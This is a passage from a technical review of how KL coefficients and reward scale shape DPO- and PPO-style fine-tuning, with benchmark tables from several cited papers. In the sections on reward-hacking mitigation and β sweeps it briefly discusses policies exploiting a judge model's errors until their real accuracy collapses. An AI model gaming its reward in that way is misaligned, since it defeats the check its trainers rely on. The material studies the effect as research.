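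With Llama-3-8B, ε-DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 46.4% on AlpacaEval 2, against 40.3% for DPO and 43.4% for β-DPO. On Arena-Hard, another chatbot benchmark, it scored 36.7% against DPO's 32.6%. With Mistral-7B, ε-DPO scored 35.6% on AlpacaEval 2 against DPO's 26.8%, but on Arena-Hard it scored only 17.2% against DPO's 16.3%, and several other methods did better on Arena-Hard. Lee and colleagues took the competitors' results from earlier papers.

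The ε-DPO paper criticizes β-DPO for adjusting β by batch, although β-DPO's own argument is about the quality of individual pairs. This makes its behavior depend on how many pairs the hardware processes at once. β-DPO also relies on the implied reward gap, which doesn't always reflect quality, and gives little weight to pairs that confuse the model. The paper reports that, in models trained with DPO, the pairs that ε-DPO would assign β⁺ had smaller implied reward gaps on average than those it would assign β⁻. β-DPO's per-pair rule would instead lower β where the gap is small.

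The two groups disagree partly because they want different effects from β. Wu and colleagues raise β to keep the policy close to the reference, while Lee and colleagues raise it to strengthen the gradient on a confusing pair. The size of the gradient, βσ(−βΔ), grows with β while βΔ is below about 1.28 and shrinks after that. Raising β on a confusing pair therefore speeds up learning, as Lee and colleagues intend, even though it lowers the final target for Δ. Raising β on an easy pair makes updates smaller, as Wu and colleagues intend, but only if the policy already predicts the label with more than about 78% confidence.

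It isn't clear how much of ε-DPO's success comes from treating pairs differently. With ε = 0.01, the coefficients of two pairs in the same batch can't differ by more than about 2%, but the shared β can change much more over training. If 70% of pairs get β⁻, 20% get β⁺ and the rest keep β, the shared value falls by about 0.5% per step and reaches a seventh of its starting value after 400 steps. Lee and colleagues found that a larger ε made both the divergence from the reference and the benchmark score rise faster, which would fit either the differences between pairs or the change in the shared β as the explanation. Comparing ε-DPO with a run that follows the same average β but gives every pair the same value would show how much the differences between pairs matter.

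ε-DPO doesn't offset reward scale, since the sign of Δ stays the same when a reward gap doubles. It also doesn't distinguish hard pairs from mislabeled ones. When the policy contradicts a label, ε-DPO strengthens the gradient whether the policy hasn't learned the distinction yet or the label is wrong.

### Later methods for individual pairs

*AdaDPO* (2026) gives the preferred and the rejected response separate coefficients. DPO's gradient with respect to a response's probability is larger when that probability is smaller, so it is usually larger for the rejected response. *AdaDPO* balances the gradients by making each coefficient proportional to the probability of its response. It doesn't target reward scale, label quality or difficulty. It also loses DPO's link to the KL-regularized optimum, because the term β log Z(x) cancels only when both responses have the same coefficient.

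*MixDPO* (2026) treats the coefficient as a random variable distributed across annotators, some of whom have stronger preferences than others. This addresses variation in how people choose, which is closer to label quality than to difficulty.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP^2DPO*, bring in outside judgment. Before training, three language models rate each pair of responses on the size of the difference between them, m, and on their confidence that the difference is real and the label right, c. Both ratings run from 0 to 1. The coefficient is

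β_i = 0.03 + 0.27 × m × c

Rating stakes and confidence separately distinguishes them, which a Bradley–Terry reward gap can't do, but multiplying the ratings combines them again. The method is meant to adjust for label quality and for how much the difference matters. It doesn't adjust for how difficult a prompt is for the model being trained, because the coefficients stay fixed throughout training.

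The method aims to learn more from serious, well-supported differences than from questions of style. But a higher β both speeds up learning and lowers the optimal log-ratio gap. Suppose a factual error has ratings of 0.9 and 0.9, and a difference in tone has ratings of 0.2 and 0.5. The coefficients are 0.249 and 0.057, so the factual pair starts with a gradient more than four times as large. But if 80% of annotators agreed with the label on each pair, the optimal gap would be 5.6 for the factual pair and 24 for the tone pair. The method therefore achieves its aim only if training stops well before the optimum.

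He et al. trained four models on about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They compared their coefficients with the best of three fixed values of β and, for three of the models, with coefficients drawn at random from the same range. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent. The default setting averages all three raters and uses three versions of the instructions. The last column shows results for the best setting they tried.

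| Model | Random β_i | Best single β | Default β_i | Best setting for β_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 6.02 | 7.45 | 6.82 | 7.55 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 39.35 | 41.08 | 41.02 | 42.15 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 32.57 | – | 31.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.02 | 34.80 | 34.19 | 34.19 |

The default setting beat random coefficients by 0.8 to 2.2 points on all three models tested with both, so the ratings probably carry some useful information. The default didn't beat a well-chosen single β on any of these models.

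## What changes in actual training runs

The formulas for optimal policies describe where training would end if it ran long enough and could change the policy on each prompt independently. Real runs stop earlier, and every update changes parameters that all prompts share. In these runs, reward scale has more than one effect.

### Coefficient and weight

Multiplying a prompt's rewards by c_x makes its contribution to the training objective c_x ( E[r] − (β/c_x) KL ). If the prompt were optimized alone, the c_x in front would not change the optimal policy, and only the coefficient β/c_x would matter. In a sum over prompts, the c_x in front also weights the prompt relative to the others. Multiplying a prompt's rewards by 4 therefore lowers its effective KL coefficient to β/4 and gives it four times the weight when an update helps some prompts and hurts others.

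Suppose a network must give the better of two responses the same probability on prompts A and B. The reward gap between the responses is 1 on A and 4 on B. On both prompts, the KL coefficient β is 1 and the reference model gives the better response a probability of 0.1. The best probability would be 0.23 for A alone and 0.86 for B alone, and the best shared probability is 0.58. If B's reward gap and β are both divided by four, to 1 and 0.25, the best probability for B alone is still 0.86, but the best shared probability falls to 0.35 because B has a quarter of its earlier weight in the shared objective.

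A prompt's reward scale affects training earlier than its KL coefficient β does. At the first step the policy equals the reference, so the KL divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. β therefore has no influence on the first update, while the reward scale already multiplies the prompt's contribution. In a short run, scaling a prompt's rewards can change the policy considerably even if changing its β would have little effect.

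### Prompts with little reward variance

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, compare the two parts of the update on each prompt. Let s be the gradient of log π(y|x) with respect to the network's parameters. The reward's part of the update is the average of s times the reward's distance from its mean, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its length:

‖g_reward(x)‖ ≤ √Var(r) × √E‖s‖²

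The variance and the average are over the current policy's responses. The gradient of a KL penalty or an entropy bonus doesn't contain the reward, so it doesn't necessarily shrink when the reward variance does. If it stays about the same size, its share of the update grows as the variance falls.

A small scale factor strengthens KL regularization relative to the reward, because it shrinks the reward gradient and leaves the penalty alone. Low reward variance caused by a success rate near 0 or 1 works differently, because it can shrink both gradients. With two responses and one parameter for the log-odds, the reward gradient is p(1 − p) times the reward gap, where p is the success rate. The penalty's gradient is p(1 − p) times the KL coefficient β times the shift in log-odds so far. Both contain the factor p(1 − p), so the balance between them depends only on the gap, β and the shift. In a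 real model, however, the penalty also acts on differences between responses with equal rewards, such as their wording, so it can stay large even when every response gets the same reward.

To measure this, Wang and colleagues sorted prompts into six equal groups by reward variance. The reward gradient grew with reward variance, while the combined gradient of the KL and entropy terms stayed flat. The paper is inconsistent about the lowest-variance group. Its text says the reward gradient nearly vanishes there, but a figure caption describes substantial gradients that carry almost no useful signal.

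They also trained four 3-billion-parameter models on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Each model was trained only on prompts from one quarter of the variance ranking.

| Prompts used for training | Success rate | Score for how much the reasoning depends on the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 21.1% | 0.95 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 |
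| Lowest variance | 11.0% | 0.73 |

High-variance prompts were clearly more useful, but these runs changed both the scale of the rewards and which prompts the model learned from. If every attempt at a puzzle earns about the same reward, the model has little to learn from it, and multiplying those rewards by 10 wouldn't help because it would amplify the noise as much as the signal.

The same problem affects the paper's remedy, which drops low-variance prompts from each update. With PPO, this raised the Sokoban success rate from 12.9% to 28.9% and the average over four tasks by 6.9 points. But dropping a prompt removes both its KL penalty and its noisy reward gradient, so we can't tell which of the two was harming training.

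Wang and colleagues blame the regularizers for "template collapse", in which a model's reasoning looks varied but hardly depends on the prompt. Their training curves give some reason to doubt that the KL penalty is at fault, because reasoning became less dependent on the prompt in the unfiltered baseline but not in runs with KL regularization. The reference model responds to the prompt, so a pull toward it may help preserve that dependence. Their finding that a penalty can dominate the update on prompts with low reward variance seems sound, but it doesn't show that the penalty is harmful.

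GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the reward variance from the upper limit on the reward gradient. But Wang and colleagues show that this division also makes the estimated gradient noisy. The estimate's error has a lower limit proportional to the share of the reward variance that comes from random noise. This share does not depend on the reward scale, and it is largest where the responses hardly differ in true quality.

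### Same target, different policy

Reference resets allow a direct test of the ideal formula, since k rounds at β have the same target as one run at β/k. Every prompt's effective coefficient falls by a factor of k, so the ratios between coefficients stay fixed, but the ratios between KL divergences can change. One round at β = 1 ends 0.07 nats from the original reference on prompt A and 1.58 nats on prompt B. Four rounds end at 1.58 nats on A but only 2.30 on B, because B was already close to its upper limit.

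*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found that resetting the reference gave higher true reward in experiments on summarizing Reddit posts. An 8-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judgment and labeled the data for a smaller reward model, whose scores served as the training reward. One run used β = 0.3 and reset the reference every 200 steps, and the other used β = 0.06 without resets, so after six rounds their targets were almost the same.

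For the 1-billion-parameter policy in this test, resets raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, even though the researchers had tuned β for both methods. Two of the other three policies improved by 8 and 16 points, and the third stayed at about 82%.

A further run kept the original reference but lowered the coefficient to β/i in round i, which gives the same target in every round as resets do. It did better than a fixed β but worse than resets, so the target can't explain why resets did better.

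The proposed explanation is that each round after the first started in a region where the reward model was more accurate, and the new reference kept the policy near that region. Lowering β with the old reference does not keep the policy there. In each round, the reward rose quickly and then leveled off. The gradient shrank only after that, and the reward model's errors on the policy's responses shrank with it. Longer rounds worked better, as this explanation predicts.

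The account is plausible but not settled. The theorem supporting it assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, which language models don't have. Resets also didn't reliably beat an ordinary KL penalty on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. The largest model's win rate there was 49.2% with resets and 52.8% without them.

### Training without a KL penalty

Many recipes for reasoning models set the KL coefficient β to zero. The optimal policy then puts all its probability on the highest-reward responses to each prompt. Multiplying the rewards by a positive factor doesn't change this optimum, but it still affects how quickly the policy reaches it.

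Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model each prompt as a choice among a few kinds of answer. For two kinds and raw rewards with a gap of c, their equation for the probability μ of the better one becomes

dμ/dt = η c [μ(1 − μ)]²

where η is the learning rate. Suppose prompts A and B have separate parameters, with gaps of 1 and 4, and both start at μ = 0.1. When B reaches 0.9, A is only at 0.20. After four times as many steps A also reaches 0.9, and in the limit both reach 1. Until then, the difference between them depends on when training stops.

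The link to the KL penalty is exact for another kind of update. Rad and colleagues describe a step that multiplies each response's probability by exp(ηr) and renormalizes. After k steps, the policy is the reference policy reweighted by exp(kηr), which is the optimum for a KL coefficient of 1/(kη). When kη is 1, prompts A and B are at 0.23 and 0.86, exactly as with a penalty of β = 1. Stopping early therefore has the same effect as the penalty, and reward scale matters just as much. Ordinary gradient steps don't follow this formula exactly, but the example shows why reward scale still matters in a finite run with β set to zero.

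Rad and colleagues varied the checker's error rates in their experiments, which is similar to varying the reward scale, though they didn't vary the scale itself. If a checker accepts correct answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, the expected reward gap is a − b instead of 1. On average, these errors multiply the reward by a − b and add an offset. The theory predicts that training reaches the same final accuracy for any positive a − b, but at different speeds.

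They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with GRPO, no KL penalty and random errors in the checker's verdicts. The model solved about 12.8% of validation problems before training. After 1,410 steps, the results were:

| a − b | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0.3, correct answers often rejected | 16.0% |
| 0.3, wrong answers often accepted | 14.6% |
| 0 | 13.4% |
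| −0.1 | 0.2% |

The runs stopped while their accuracies still differed, so they show the effect on speed but can't show that the end point is the same. The two rows for 0.3 also show that errors don't just scale the reward. GRPO's standardization would cancel a pure scale factor, but it can't cancel random errors, because they add to the standard deviation as well as shrinking the gap. When Rad and colleagues add a KL penalty to their equations, the final accuracy depends on a − b and β.

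Without a penalty, training can also improve performance on some prompts while reducing it on others. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH test problems, divided into five groups by initial accuracy. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.9% in the easiest group and fell by 0.9 to 2.3 points in the other four. These changes are small, but they are consistent with prompts competing for the same parameters. If prompts do compete, the weight given to each one affects the outcome.

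### Sweeps over β

If the right β depends on the reward, a developer who changes the reward should expect to tune β again. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that tuning β was important for PPO training. They also compared reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, trained on the same preference data. The larger one raised the policy's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 53.0% to 58.0%, but its average over all benchmarks only from 62.2% to 62.8%. Two reward models can differ in the scale of their rewards as well as in accuracy, and this comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

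*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* provides a more informative comparison. It trained the same two policies on the same math problems with two sources of reward, an exact answer check and a small language model acting as judge. The correctness reward ranged from 0 to 2 in both cases. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

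| Policy size and reward | β = 0 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, answer check | 52.1 | 44.2 |
| 1.5 billion, answer check | 72.9 | 72.4 |
| 0.5 billion, judge | 20.7 | 24.2 |
| 1.5 billion, judge | 1.9 | 55.5 |

The KL penalty was useless or harmful with the answer check, but with the judge it kept the larger policy from collapsing. The best β therefore depended on the reward. Both rewards had the same range, so this was probably because the policy could exploit the judge's errors, not because the judge's rewards were larger. The researchers compared only two values of β in this experiment and didn't tune it.

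In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested more values of β, five in all, from 0.1 to 0.002. They trained a policy to write stories with online DPO, which repeatedly samples pairs of new responses and uses a judge model to pick the better one. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge then rated the policies. The smallest β gave the highest rating, with a peak of 1,122 against about 378 for the largest. Smaller values weren't always better, since 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01. Because the best value was at the edge of the range, the optimum may be lower still.

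This sweep used a single training judge, so it can't show on its own that a good β depends on the reward. In addition, online DPO uses only the judge's choice between two responses, so the scale of the judge's reward doesn't affect training.

All of these sweeps change β for every prompt at once. They can find a value that works well on average, but they leave the ratios between prompts' effective coefficients unchanged, so they don't test the effect of per-prompt reward scale.

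### Testing per-prompt scale

In one set of training runs, the reward scale varied by prompt, though not to test its effect. Raychev and colleagues trained some of their judges with GRPO and gave correct verdicts an extra point when most of the judge's verdicts were right in both orders of the two stories. This doubled the reward for correct verdicts on some prompts but not others. They point out that GRPO's standardization canceled the bonus almost exactly. They didn't train without standardization, so the runs don't show how the doubling would have affected training.

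Other experiments come close but also change something else. KAPPO sets a coefficient for each prompt, but bases it on the prompt's difficulty. The four-option test of GRPO's stationary policies had no KL penalty.

A clean experiment would choose half of the prompts at random, so that the two halves don't differ systematically in difficulty or label quality. It would then compare four runs that differ only in how they treat the chosen half:

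| Run | Change on the chosen half | Effective coefficient | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | β | 1 |
| Scaled rewards | Rewards × 4 | β/4 | 4 |
| Coefficient only | β ÷ 4 | β/4 | 1 |
| Weight only | Rewards and β × 4 | β | 4 |

All four runs should use the same starting model, reward source, prompts, optimizer settings and number of steps. The algorithm must not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, and any limit on the size of the gradient should be loose enough not to hide the difference in weight. The researchers would measure the KL divergence on each half at several points in training, along with a true reward that training doesn't use.

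Early in training, the policy is still near the reference and β has little influence, so the run with scaled rewards should resemble the weight-only run. If the network can fit each prompt separately and training runs long enough, the scaled-reward run should end up resembling the coefficient-only run. If it still resembles the weight-only run when training stops, the scale factor has acted mainly through the prompt's weight, and the formula for the optimal policy poorly predicts the result of a run of that length.
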